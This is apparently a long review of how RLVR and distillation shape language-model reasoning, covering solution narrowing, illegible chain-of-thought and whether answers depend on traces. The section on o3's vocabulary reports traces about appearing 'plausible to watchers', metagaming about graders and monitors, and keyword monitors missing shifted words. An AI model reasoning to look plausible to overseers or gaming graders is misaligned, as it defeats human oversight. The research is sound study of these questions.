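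For a closer look, the researchers turned the responses into graphs. They converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, sorted the sentences into 2,000 groups, and drew an arrow whenever a sentence from one group followed a sentence from another. Each group is a node, roughly equivalent to a kind of step. When they ranked the nodes by how often the model visited them, the frequency fell roughly exponentially:

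frequency ∝ e^(−λ × rank)

A large λ means that frequency falls steeply with rank, so a few kinds of step make up most of the reasoning. RLVR multiplied λ by about 2.5, and SFT cut it to about a third. If frequency halved every 30 ranks in the base model, it would halve every 12 after RLVR and every 90 after SFT. The number of connections per node and the share of shortest routes passing through each node changed in the same direction.

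The base model's graph had separate communities of steps with few links between them. RLVR reorganized it around a few hubs, and SFT connected it more evenly. Both methods increased the share of small loops, which may reflect the model returning to an earlier step. These comparisons use published models with different training data, so the methods may not explain all of the difference. But the researchers got similar results when they fine-tuned a 1.5B model themselves on the thousand s1.1 traces.

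### Right answers from wrong traces

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴) of solving a given problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model's success at such a large k may therefore be partly due to luck.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the trace are correct. An 8B model distilled from an updated R1 checked each trace several times, and the researchers inspected some of the disputed cases by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO model trained from it.

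On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model scored clearly higher on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, perhaps because its problems could not have been in the base model's training data. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, whose physics questions and free-form answers are unlike DAPO's training problems.

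Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing. They removed the AIME problems that a model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18, and the base model still caught up with the trained model. They also read the traces behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. But the AIME samples are tiny, and these were 7B models, so the checks don't rule out that guessing played a larger role in Wen and colleagues' 32B comparison. The automatic checker may also be more lenient toward the tidy traces of a trained model.

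Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding answers can improve traces. Suppose 30% of a model's traces are correct, a correct trace leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one does so 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. A correct trace has an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.41) / 0.49 = +1.0, and a flawed one (0.2 − 0.41) / 0.49 = −0.4. GRPO therefore favours correct traces as long as they lead to right answers more often than flawed ones do.

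The training pressure on a question ends when all its rollouts have the right answer. In the researchers' own DAPO run, many training questions reached that point after about 400 steps, although for the median question only about 70% of the right answers had a correct trace. The flaws in the remaining traces no longer affected the reward.

The better traces are also useful for training other models. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on the DAPO model's traces, it nearly matched the DAPO model. Kim and colleagues got a similar result with a 1.5B-parameter model. Training on the RLVR model's correct responses raised test accuracy from 62.6% to 74.2%, while training on the base model's own correct responses raised it only to 63.4%. They infer that the base model couldn't have produced the RLVR responses. Those responses may only have been very rare in the base model, but RLVR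 clearly did more than repeat the base model's typical successes.

### Longer training and harder tasks

Most of the evidence for narrowing comes from short runs. Yue and colleagues' longest controlled run had 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and they left open whether much more training would change the result. ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, tested prolonged RLVR on a distilled 1.5B model. According to Wen and colleagues, its developers found new reasoning patterns but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. They suspected that earlier experiments had covered a single subject and stopped before real exploration began.

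Matsutani and colleagues' counts partly test this claim, because the last row of the table of distinct traces covers the ProRL model. That model kept all of its correct paths on the 2024 AIME, unlike the model trained with RLVR alone. However, it lost just over half on the 2025 AIME and more than a third on AMC 2023. Prolonged training may add some solutions, but it evidently doesn't prevent narrowing elsewhere.

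Coding is a good test because a program rarely passes every hidden test by luck. Wen and colleagues compared DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B with AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which NVIDIA trained from it with RLVR. The RLVR model had higher pass@k on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, up to 1,024 attempts. Skywork-OR1, a model from another project, also stayed ahead of the distilled model on the newest version, though at large k the two differed only on medium and hard problems. But Yue and colleagues had tested DeepCoder-14B, another coding model trained from a distilled one, and found the usual pattern, in which the starting model catches up as the number of attempts grows. So training a distilled model on coding with RLVR does not always widen its range of solutions.

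Zhou and Li found another exception in OLMo-3 7B, whose developers used SFT, then training on pairs of better and worse responses, then RLVR. RLVR raised its average pass@1 on six mathematics tests from 50.8% to 61.3% and its pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, while the variety of its first calculations fell only slightly. In a Qwen 7B model that went straight from pretraining to RLVR, pass@64 rose only from 75.4% to 76.0%, and the variety of first calculations fell by 30%. Imitation before RLVR seems to preserve some of the range of solutions, though 64 attempts may be too few to reveal a later crossover.

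A different remedy is to help the model earn its first reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that standard RLVR gets no signal from the problems at the edge of a model's ability. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B was given part of a teacher's trace for each of 128 problems and had to finish it. The given part shrank to nothing during training. Two versions of this method raised the average score by 9.0 and 10.5 points, while SFT on the complete traces for the same problems raised it by 3.0. The hints still came from a teacher, so the method combines reinforcement learning and distillation. A few hundred more traces might also have made SFT more competitive.

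### A proof about backtracking

Range also depends on what a model does after a wrong turn. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, proved that training on shortest solutions doesn't teach a model to retreat efficiently, whereas reinforcement learning can. Their model walks through a map in search of a target:

- The path from the start leads to a fork with W branches, and each branch ends at a possible target.
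- Each branch has K stages in a row, and each stage has L parallel links between the same two points.
- The model's next step depends only on the link and direction it has just taken. It can't see the target, so it has to search.
- Pretraining has taught it the map exactly, and at every point it picks evenly among all the links, including the one it came by.

SFT uses only shortest paths to the target, which all go forward, so the model learns to go forward reliably but its behaviour when walking back doesn't change. When it reaches the end of a wrong branch, it turns around. At the near side of each stage, one link continues toward the fork and L links lead forward again. With L = 5, the model continues toward the fork only one time in six. Otherwise it turns around and, because of its training, walks straight to the dead end. The expected search time grows in proportion to W × Lᴷ.

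In RLVR, the model earns 1 for reaching the target and loses a fixed amount for every step. Its attempts include wrong branches. Turning around again while backing out of one wastes steps, so the model learns to keep going back until it reaches the fork. The search time then grows in proportion to W × K. In a simulation with W = 15, K = 15 and L = 5, the search settled at 900 steps. For comparison, 5¹⁵ is about 30 billion.

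This version of the proof depends on the length penalty because each attempt continues until it reaches the target. Every attempt therefore earns the same reward for success, and only the penalty distinguishes good searches from bad ones. Wei and Kim expect a limit on the number of steps would work as well. They also show that much of the gap disappears if a separate program stops the model from taking the same link twice in the same direction. The SFT model's search time then grows as W × K × L, so it is slower by a factor of L instead of Lᴷ.

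The paper's last theorem is the most relevant to distillation. If a fresh copy of the pretrained model learns by SFT from the RLVR model's traces, including the wrong branches and the backtracking, its search time also grows as W × K. Imitation can therefore teach backtracking, and the earlier weakness came from examples that contained no mistakes. Reasoning traces from a model like R1 contain false starts, so the first theorem applies better to training on textbook solutions than to modern distillation.

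In practice, student models may not learn to backtrack. In their physics experiment, Woodward and colleagues gave each model 100 attempts at each of 80 problems. SFT on correct traces lowered their measure of backtracking from 24.2 to 14.4, although it produced the longest traces. Reinforcement learning left the overall amount of backtracking about the same but shifted it toward problems the model could solve. It also increased the average length of correct attempts from 3,594 to 5,399 tokens.

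The proof concerns speed, so it doesn't contradict the evidence for narrowing. Both models eventually reach every target. All targets are equally common in training, and Wei and Kim made each branch equally likely whenever the model returns to the fork. Zhou and Li found that the narrowing in real RLVR happens at exactly this kind of opening choice.

### What the disagreement turns on

The dispute is partly about what counts as a new solution. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts a base model would solve every problem. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 30%, the solution counts as new if the base model gets 100 attempts, but not if it gets 100,000. Kim and colleagues treat a problem as out of reach after 256 failed attempts, which shows with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1.2%.

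The right k depends on how the model is used. Someone with a reliable checker, such as a set of software tests, can run a model hundreds of times and keep whatever passes, so a drop in pass@256 means fewer problems solved. Without a checker, the usual method is to take the most common answer. With 256 attempts, RLVR raised the accuracy of that answer from 72.0% to 80.8% for Kim and colleagues' 1.5B model, even though pass@256 fell slightly.

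An easy test leaves little room for RLVR to add solutions. Yue and colleagues' 7B base model already had a pass@256 of 96.2% on MATH-500. The AIME is harder, but its answers are short enough that a model may guess them within the number of attempts (k) at which base models catch up. Coding tests avoid both problems, and their results differ between models.

The best-supported conclusion is that short RLVR runs on a base model usually narrow the range of solutions it produces, at least in mathematics. The Countdown results are especially convincing because the researchers could list every solution and show which ones disappeared. The broader claim that RLVR can never add solutions has much weaker support, given the coding results and OLMo-3's gains after its earlier stages.

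## Why some traces become hard to read

An answer check gives a correct answer the same reward whether the trace leading to it is in clean English or a mix of English and Chinese. Reinforcement learning can therefore change a model's wording in ways that make its traces harder to follow. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, and about whether the odd wording comes from the reward or from earlier training text.

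### Kinds of hard-to-read text

Some traces are hard to read only because they switch languages or use abbreviations. Others contain words whose purpose nobody has worked out. These examples are from DeepSeek-V3.2 and o3, a successor to OpenAI's o1.

| Difficulty | Example | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed languages | 至少 ("at least") in the middle of an English trace | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Terse shorthand | "Dg" for "Dog" and "Fs" for "Fish" | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
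| Familiar words with new meanings | "we also want to appear plausible to watchers" | o3 |
| Repeated words without evident function | "illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" | o3 |

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn quotes both o3 passages in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025). In the first, "watchers" seems to refer to people who may be checking the model's work.

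A reader can translate a Chinese word and usually expand an abbreviation. It is harder to notice when an English word changes meaning, because the sentence still looks ordinary. Even experts may disagree about whether the meaning has changed. One commenter on 1a3orn's post thought "watchers" was a natural word for anyone who imagines an audience for their thoughts. Repeated strings are easy to notice but may contain no message.

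Random gibberish is a separate problem. One R1 trace included the words "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". Text like this can come from a fault in the software running the model, so it isn't necessarily evidence about training.

### Legibility scores and a failed replication

Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) tried to measure the problem across several reasoning models. R1 answered 100 science questions from GPQA Diamond three times each, without the multiple-choice options. GPT-4o scored every trace for illegibility, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. It described traces that scored 5 as "moderately legible".

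| Model | Average illegibility in Jose's paper |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 4.59 |
| R1 | 4.30 |
| QwQ | 3.78 |
| Models distilled from R1 | About 3.3 |

Claude was the exception. In October 2025, before the paper came out, Jose wrote that R1, Grok 4 and, to a lesser extent, QwQ had strange traces, and that only Anthropic's models seemed not to have them.

The score for R1 turned out to be unreliable. Jose had used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies hosting open-weight models, and it had sent all the R1 requests to a host called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2026) ran the same code on the same questions with a different host, Novita.

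| R1 on GPQA Diamond | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Novita's copy of R1 wrote no trace that scored above 5, and it also gave better answers. The difference in answers was largest on questions where Targon's traces were worst. Where those traces averaged 7 or more, Targon got 78% of the questions wrong, compared with 48% for Novita. Both hosts seem to have stored the model's weights in the same compressed 8-bit format, so compression alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Most likely, Targon had set the model up incorrectly. nostalgebraist had seen such faults before, and they produced gibberish in final answers as well as in traces.

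Jose found this convincing and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its conclusions. Jose also mentioned a smaller problem, that the grader had given high scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. Other parts of the paper may still hold. Jose suspects, without much confidence, that the results for Qwen models depend less on the host. In another test, with 100 samples for each of 100 questions, more legible traces were hardly any more accurate overall.

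The scores can't show whether distilled students write more readable traces than their teacher, R1. In Jose's data, where lower scores mean more readable traces, the students score about 3.3 and R1 scores 4.30. The students look less readable than R1 when compared with its new score of 2.28. But the students may also have run on faulty hosts, so neither comparison is fair. DeepSeek removed traces with mixed languages and long paragraphs from the students' training data, which is some reason to expect their traces to be readable.

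Other people have also had trouble finding illegible traces in ordinary use. nostalgebraist reports that R1's traces on GPQA are long but fluent throughout, while o3's soon fill up with strange words. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, an April 2026 post on LessWrong, describes how hard it is to reproduce o3's kind of text in open models and the limits of using a language model as the judge. A single score is also a crude measure, because a dense derivation that a chemist could follow and a string of random words can both get a high score.

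### o3's vocabulary

The evidence for o3 is stronger because it comes from people with access to the raw traces. Bronson Schoen and colleagues compared word frequencies in o3's traces with those in ordinary web text and found that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the traces.

These words were more common on GPQA's science questions than in tests for scheming, in which a model might deceive its developers, so the unusual scenarios in those tests can't be the main reason for the vocabulary.

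*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, published by OpenAI in March 2026, tracks several words through o3's training. Metagaming here means reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored from outside the scenario. The researchers used five test scenarios to study checkpoints from a stretch of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

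Early in that stretch, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to graders or monitors outside the scenario. This is the clearest published example of words changing meaning during reinforcement learning, because it follows one model over time.

Comparing word counts with web text easily finds "disclaim" and "illusions", which are far more common in the traces, but it can miss "scoreboard", an ordinary word that has acquired a special use. OpenAI needed extensive manual review to find such terms. A program that searches traces for words like "grader" or "test" could miss them too.

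o3's traces also mention Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in connection with almost anything to do with safety or evaluation. In the five scenarios, the word "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI". METR, a group that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes realized it was in a test but named the wrong organization, such as Redwood Research. OpenAI suggests in its post that the model may not always be mistaken about who built the test, because it uses the name so loosely.

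The repeated strings seem to have developed differently from the shifted meanings. After using reinforcement learning to improve o3's capabilities, OpenAI gave the model safety training that included SFT on traces. According to Schoen, strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were much rarer before this safety training than in the released model. This surprised Schoen, who had understood that safety training made little difference to legibility.

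The earlier traces weren't normal English either. In the examples from late in the capabilities stage, the model writes that monitors "can inspect vantage of conversation" and uses "Myself" where most people would write "I". Later training seems to have turned some of these odd words into long repetitions. OpenAI has released only a small number of the early traces, and nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison.

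### Strange text in other models

o3 isn't the only model with unusual traces, though the others have different and mostly milder symptoms. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a 2026 coding model, includes measurements by the evaluator Apollo Research. It found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. In a trace of 10,000 tokens, that would be 55 tokens instead of one or two.

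Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense in context as substitutes for English ones. They appeared more often when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop. Their average frequency is a poor guide to how hard any one trace is to read, because they may be concentrated in a few bad stretches.

According to *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a coding model it trained, gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer at the start of reinforcement learning. It can increase again later, when some attempts that contain gibberish succeed and training reinforces every token in them. Meta saw this especially in software engineering tasks, where an attempt could last for 128 turns and 131,000 tokens. The reward came at the end and depended mainly on whether the finished code passed hidden tests, so an attempt could succeed despite a stretch of gibberish in one turn.

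Meta's solution was to throw out any attempt that contained a token meeting two conditions:

token number > 100,000 and log p < −log(128,256) − 2

Here p is the probability the model gave the token when it wrote it, and 128,256 is the vocabulary size. Higher-numbered tokens tend to be rarer. A completely random choice would give each token a probability of 1 in 128,256. The limit is lower by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so a rare token triggers the filter only if its probability was below about 1 in 950,000. Meta tuned the limits to avoid discarding good attempts, and the filter stopped the increase in gibberish.

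The filter catches text to which the model gives very low probability. It wouldn't catch o3's "watchers", which o3 had learned to write with high probability.

Anthropic's recent models have also become harder to read, though less dramatically than o3. The 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret than that of prior models" and attributes this to more jargon and difficult language. That sounds more like an expert's notes than like o3's repeated strings, but dense notes can also be hard to check.

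### Possible explanations

Several of these changes may have separate causes. 1a3orn lists six possibilities and stresses that more than one can be true. Four are useful compression, accidental habits, filler that resets the context, and drift. The examples here offer little direct evidence for the other two, deliberate concealment and conflict between different parts of what the model has learned.

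**Useful compression.** A model may develop its own way of writing because it helps the model solve problems in fewer tokens. A word starts with a slightly unusual sense, other words follow, and eventually the trace is in something like a private language. If so, removing the special words should hurt accuracy a lot. 1a3orn also expects such a language to follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, a pattern found in all human languages:

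frequency ∝ 1 / (rank + b)ᵃ

The most common word has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on, and a and b are constants fitted to the text. A match would be only weak evidence of a useful language, because a model that copies human text badly could also produce a match.

**Accidental habits.** In this account, the strange words have no function. Training rewarded them because they happened to appear in successful attempts. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so a strange word that follows good reasoning becomes more likely along with the reasoning. 1a3orn calls these words spandrels, a term from biology for by-products of evolution. If this is right, removing them should make little or no difference.

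Jose favours the view that the words have a small indirect use. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so even a meaningless token gives it another round of computation. Jose would expect accuracy to fall slightly without the words.

One informal test suggests that o3's repeated strings are at least not a code it can explain. o3 was asked to work out the meaning of "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim", a phrase made of words from its own traces. It counted letters, tried synonyms and looked for ciphers, then wrote the same 14-word string 14 times without connecting it to the question. Schoen objects that a model may treat a phrase in a user's message differently from the same phrase in its own trace. That is a fair point, but it is still hard to see what the later repetitions could add.

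**Filler may reset the context.** A model that is stuck on a problem can't stop writing and take a break, as a person might by going for a walk, but it could fill its trace with irrelevant words until its failed attempts are hundreds of tokens back. In one o3 trace, a long run of "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" ends with "Ok I'm going insane. Let's step back." The model then returns to the question and answers it.

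We would also see this sequence if the model fell into a loop by accident and eventually escaped. Replacing the strange words with neutral text of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations. If filler is useful as a break, most replacements should work about as well. METR's tests of GPT-5 also found long rows of dots, nearly always in blocks of 16, which could be tested the same way.

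A model's use of words may also drift simply because nothing keeps it the same. In one group of attempts, a word like "watchers" may happen to appear mostly in the successes, so training makes the model slightly more likely to use it. Such accidents mostly cancel out over many groups, but an answer check doesn't restore the word's original frequency or meaning, so small changes can accumulate over a long run.

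A KL penalty should slow this down, but DeepSeek gave it very little weight for R1-Zero, and Meta left it out altogether for *CWM*.

Experiments that remove strange words put the trained model in an unfamiliar situation, because it normally writes those words, and its accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Hu and colleagues' ban on words like "wait" and "but" had the same weakness. A small drop in accuracy therefore fits all four explanations, and only a very large drop or none at all would be informative.

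### Whether shorthand saves tokens

Compression is the easiest explanation to test, because tokens are easy to count. It seems plausible at first because DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a penalty for long responses, and the model's traces become terser as they go on. They drop verbs such as "is" and "are" and the spaces in lists like "1,2,3,4".

After writing the typology, its author examined V3.2's traces on logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The model had shortened the animals' names, but a length penalty counts tokens, and a shorter word doesn't always take fewer of them:

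| Full word | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

A common English word is often a single token, while an unusual abbreviation may need two. None of these four abbreviations saves any tokens. One passage of V3.2's reasoning took 92 tokens in shorthand, about 3% more than the 89 it took with the full words restored.

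The result makes more sense if the model is imitating people. Someone taking notes by hand or on a keyboard saves effort by writing "Dg", and the model was trained on many such notes. A spelling mistake in another trace also suggests imitation. The model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道, which means roughly "also don't know". The last characters are both pronounced "dào", and people who type Chinese by its sound easily pick the wrong one. A model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from human text.

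This is good evidence that V3.2 hasn't developed a new, efficient language, but it doesn't rule out all compression. The passage is short, and the abbreviations are only part of the shorthand. Leaving out "is" does save a token, and a length penalty would reward that. The penalty may have pushed the model toward a human note-taking style that is shorter overall, even if some of its abbreviations don't save tokens.

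An informal experiment on LessWrong looked for compression in a different way, by measuring how varied a model's choice of tokens is. The measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the text that each token makes up. If a text uses four tokens equally often, H is 2 bits per token. If one of them makes up 70% of the text and the others 10% each, H falls to about 1.36. A model that packed more information into each token should have a higher value. For a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, however, the traces averaged about 0.7 bits lower than the text of an ordinary chat version that had instructions to think before answering. Qwen3-8B's traces were also less varied than its normal answers.

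The evidence is weak because the measure ignores word order, and chat answers contain varied adjectives that add little information. Training might also remove those adjectives first and compress the reasoning only later. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-8B mainly by distillation, so its traces may not show the effects of heavy reinforcement learning.

### Drift or starting traces

The main dispute in 2026 was about what happens if a developer rewards right answers and takes no special care to keep traces readable. Schoen argues that the meanings of words will drift significantly unless the developer intervenes. nostalgebraist and 1a3orn are not convinced. They think a trace's style depends heavily on the traces the model learned from before reinforcement learning, and that traces could end up readable or unreadable depending on details of the training.

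Schoen compares the likely result to hurried personal notes, which only the person who wrote them can follow, and doesn't predict an entirely new language or o3's repeated strings. Schoen also acknowledges that developers could probably prevent much of the drift at little cost. The evidence for this view includes o3's changing vocabulary, R1-Zero's mixed languages, the gibberish in Meta's training run and the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex.

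The sceptics see o3 as an outlier. Models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, the Qwen team and several other developers write traces that are much closer to ordinary English, and some of these models are more capable than o3. This suggests that strong reasoning doesn't require strange language. The sceptics also suspect, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed it, that GPT-5 and its successors were trained partly on o3's traces. If so, unusual words in the later models' traces would come from o3 and shouldn't count as separate evidence of drift.

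Schoen replies that nobody outside these companies knows what they did to keep their traces readable. nostalgebraist objects that if an unreadable trace counts as evidence of drift, and a readable one is taken only as a sign that the developer intervened, then no trace from a finished model could count against the theory.

Experiments in which the training is known avoid this problem, and they give some support to both sides. The best evidence for drift is DeepSeek's test on its distilled Qwen 7B model, which started out readable but mixed languages more and more without a language reward. But the test covers one small model, and mixing languages is a much simpler change than giving a word a new meaning.

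However, in Kou and colleagues' runs, reinforcement learning hardly ever introduced "wait" in base models that didn't already use the word. It seems much better at changing how often a model shows an existing habit than at creating a new one. But these runs tracked only a few words, and a word's meaning can change without the word becoming more common.

*CWM* also shows how persistent a starting style can be. Meta first fine-tuned the model on reasoning traces enclosed in special tokens. Early reinforcement learning runs began with long traces and improved slowly. When Meta replaced the special tokens with ordinary "think" tags, responses became shorter and more varied, and final performance was significantly better. Meta thinks the special tokens tied the model to the style of its fine-tuning data, while the new tags let it develop its own reasoning.

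These results suggest that both sides are partly right. Starting traces largely determine which habits a model has available, but long training on answers alone can still move it away from a readable style. How far a large model would move is unknown. The experiments do not establish either side's strongest claim, that drift is the normal outcome or that a good start prevents it.

### What the companies say about training on traces

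It would help to know which models' training acted directly on their traces. According to a comment on 1a3orn's post in October 2025, OpenAI had said that it didn't train against the content of traces, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI hadn't said whether they did.

Under OpenAI's policy, o3's traces still received some direct training, because its safety training used SFT on example traces. This differs from lowering the model's reward when a monitor flags its reasoning, but it still affects the wording directly. If Schoen's comparison is right, the safety training made the repeated strings more common. Direct training can evidently make a trace less readable, so we can't assume that a readable trace had more of it than an unreadable one.

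Anthropic has since said that it used to supervise traces directly during reinforcement learning and stopped doing so with the Claude 4.5 models. Before reinforcement learning, those models were still trained on traces written by earlier Claude models. Anthropic also disclosed that, in some training episodes for several recent models, it had accidentally sent traces to the system that assigns rewards. That system had no instructions about what to do with them.

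Both sides can explain Claude's readable traces from these facts. Claude's traces started clear and stayed clear after Anthropic stopped supervising them, as the sceptics' theory predicts. Schoen can instead argue that supervision made the traces clear in the first place and that later models inherited its effects. The accidental exposure to the grader may also have put some pressure on the traces, though nobody has shown in which direction.

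Mythos 5's denser reasoning could be the beginning of drift now that direct supervision has ended, but it could equally come from a change in its training data or from a more capable model using more specialist language on harder problems. To separate these causes, Anthropic would have to compare checkpoints of the same model on the same questions, as OpenAI did for o3.

A controlled experiment could answer the question more directly. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on plain traces and another on traces full of odd vocabulary, then train both with the same long reinforcement learning run, rewarding only their answers. The two copies' traces should remain different if the starting traces determine readability, but the plain copy's traces should become steadily harder to read if outcome rewards cause drift regardless of the starting point.

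## Whether the answer depends on the trace

A trace can be readable and still have no effect on the answer. A model may reach an answer as soon as it has read the question, then write out reasoning that leads to it. To test for this, researchers cut traces short, alter them or insert errors, and check whether the answer changes.

### Readable, used and sufficient traces

A trace is readable if a person can follow it. The model uses the trace if removing the trace would change its answer. The trace is sufficient if an outsider could work out the answer from the trace alone.

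A model that has memorized the cafeteria problem and its answer, 9, may still write 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. That trace is readable and sufficient, but the model would have answered 9 without it. Another model might rely heavily on a few words of shorthand that no one else can understand. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), which studies models that rate image quality, distinguishes a trace that can support the answer from one that the model must use to produce it.

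Papers in this field call a trace "faithful" if it has one of these properties, or if it mentions whatever influenced the answer. Some of their results seem to conflict only because the papers measure different things.

### Measuring causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured both use and sufficiency before and after RLVR. For the first, which they call causal importance, they cut the trace off at each token, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability of the answer it gave after the full trace:

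causal importance = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

T is the number of tokens in the trace, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities after one token, two tokens and so on. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are. It is 0 when they are equal and can't exceed about 0.69.

In a trace with ten cut points, the answer's probability might be 0.1 at the first nine and 0.95 at the last. The divergence between 0.1 and 0.95 is about 0.43, so the score is 9 × 0.43 / 10, or about 0.39. If the probability is 0.95 throughout, the score is 0, because the model would have given the same answer at any point.

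The score also depends on where in the trace the model finds the answer. If the model needs the first tenth to find it and spends the rest checking it, only one cut point contributes and the score is about 0.04. Traces with a lot of rechecking may therefore score low even when the answer depends on them.

To measure sufficiency, a program deletes the answer from the trace, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, tries to work it out again, once with the question and once with the trace alone. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The test is generous because a trace can pass with some steps missing, but a low score is good evidence that the trace is too vague to check. Yu and colleagues got nearly the same results with GPT-4.1-mini as the second model.

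### What RLVR did on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated problems such as small sudokus, letter counting and matrix manipulation. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so cutting the trace short made little difference to the answer.

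In an extreme case, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was trained on futoshiki, a number-grid puzzle. By the end of training, its trace read "reasoning process here", a placeholder it had copied from its prompt.

The researchers then trained the same model to answer directly, with no trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well, with final accuracy about 5 points higher on average. On the other tasks, the model trained with a trace was 18 points more accurate. So the low scores mostly seem to come from tasks the model can learn to do without a trace, and they needn't mean that the model is hiding its real reasoning.

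RLVR can also make the answer depend more on the trace. Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the hardest level of MATH problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. These problems are hard to solve without written working, so attempts with useful traces are more likely to earn the reward.

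Tasks with high scores before training also tended to have high scores afterwards, with a correlation of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency.

The main models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and a limit of 1,024 tokens per trace, while R1's traces are often more than ten times that long. Every researcher interviewed for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, acknowledged that negative results from small open models may not hold for the newest commercial ones.

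### A few good traces before reinforcement learning

If RLVR mostly builds on the traces a model already writes, starting with better traces should help. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. They had OpenAI's o3-mini write solutions as if teaching a student, then fine-tuned the 3B model on up to 512 of them before RLVR. They trained the model to predict the traces but not the final answers.

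| Teacher traces before RLVR | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0.05 | Under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | About 0.18 to 0.28 | About 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the teacher's traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger sets. On a matrix task, the model began writing out the matrix after each operation, whereas before it had only restated the instructions.

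This is distillation on a tiny scale, and it changed how the model used its trace throughout the reinforcement learning that followed. Just two to eight examples raised sufficiency a lot. But Yu and colleagues chose these eight tasks because their scores were so low, which left a lot of room for improvement. The same treatment might do little on tasks where the trace already matters. The teacher's traces also contained worked examples of each task, so some of the gain in accuracy could come from learning the task itself.

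### Distilled models compared with RLVR models

Several studies compare finished RL-trained and distilled models, and their conclusions differ. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested models on six mathematics and logic tasks. They replaced a model's reasoning with random reasoning, and separately added a remark to the question that suggested a wrong answer (such as "I think the answer is..."). Ideally, the answer should depend on the reasoning and not on the remark. R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with RLVR, met this standard on five of the six tasks. Three models distilled from R1 met it on three.

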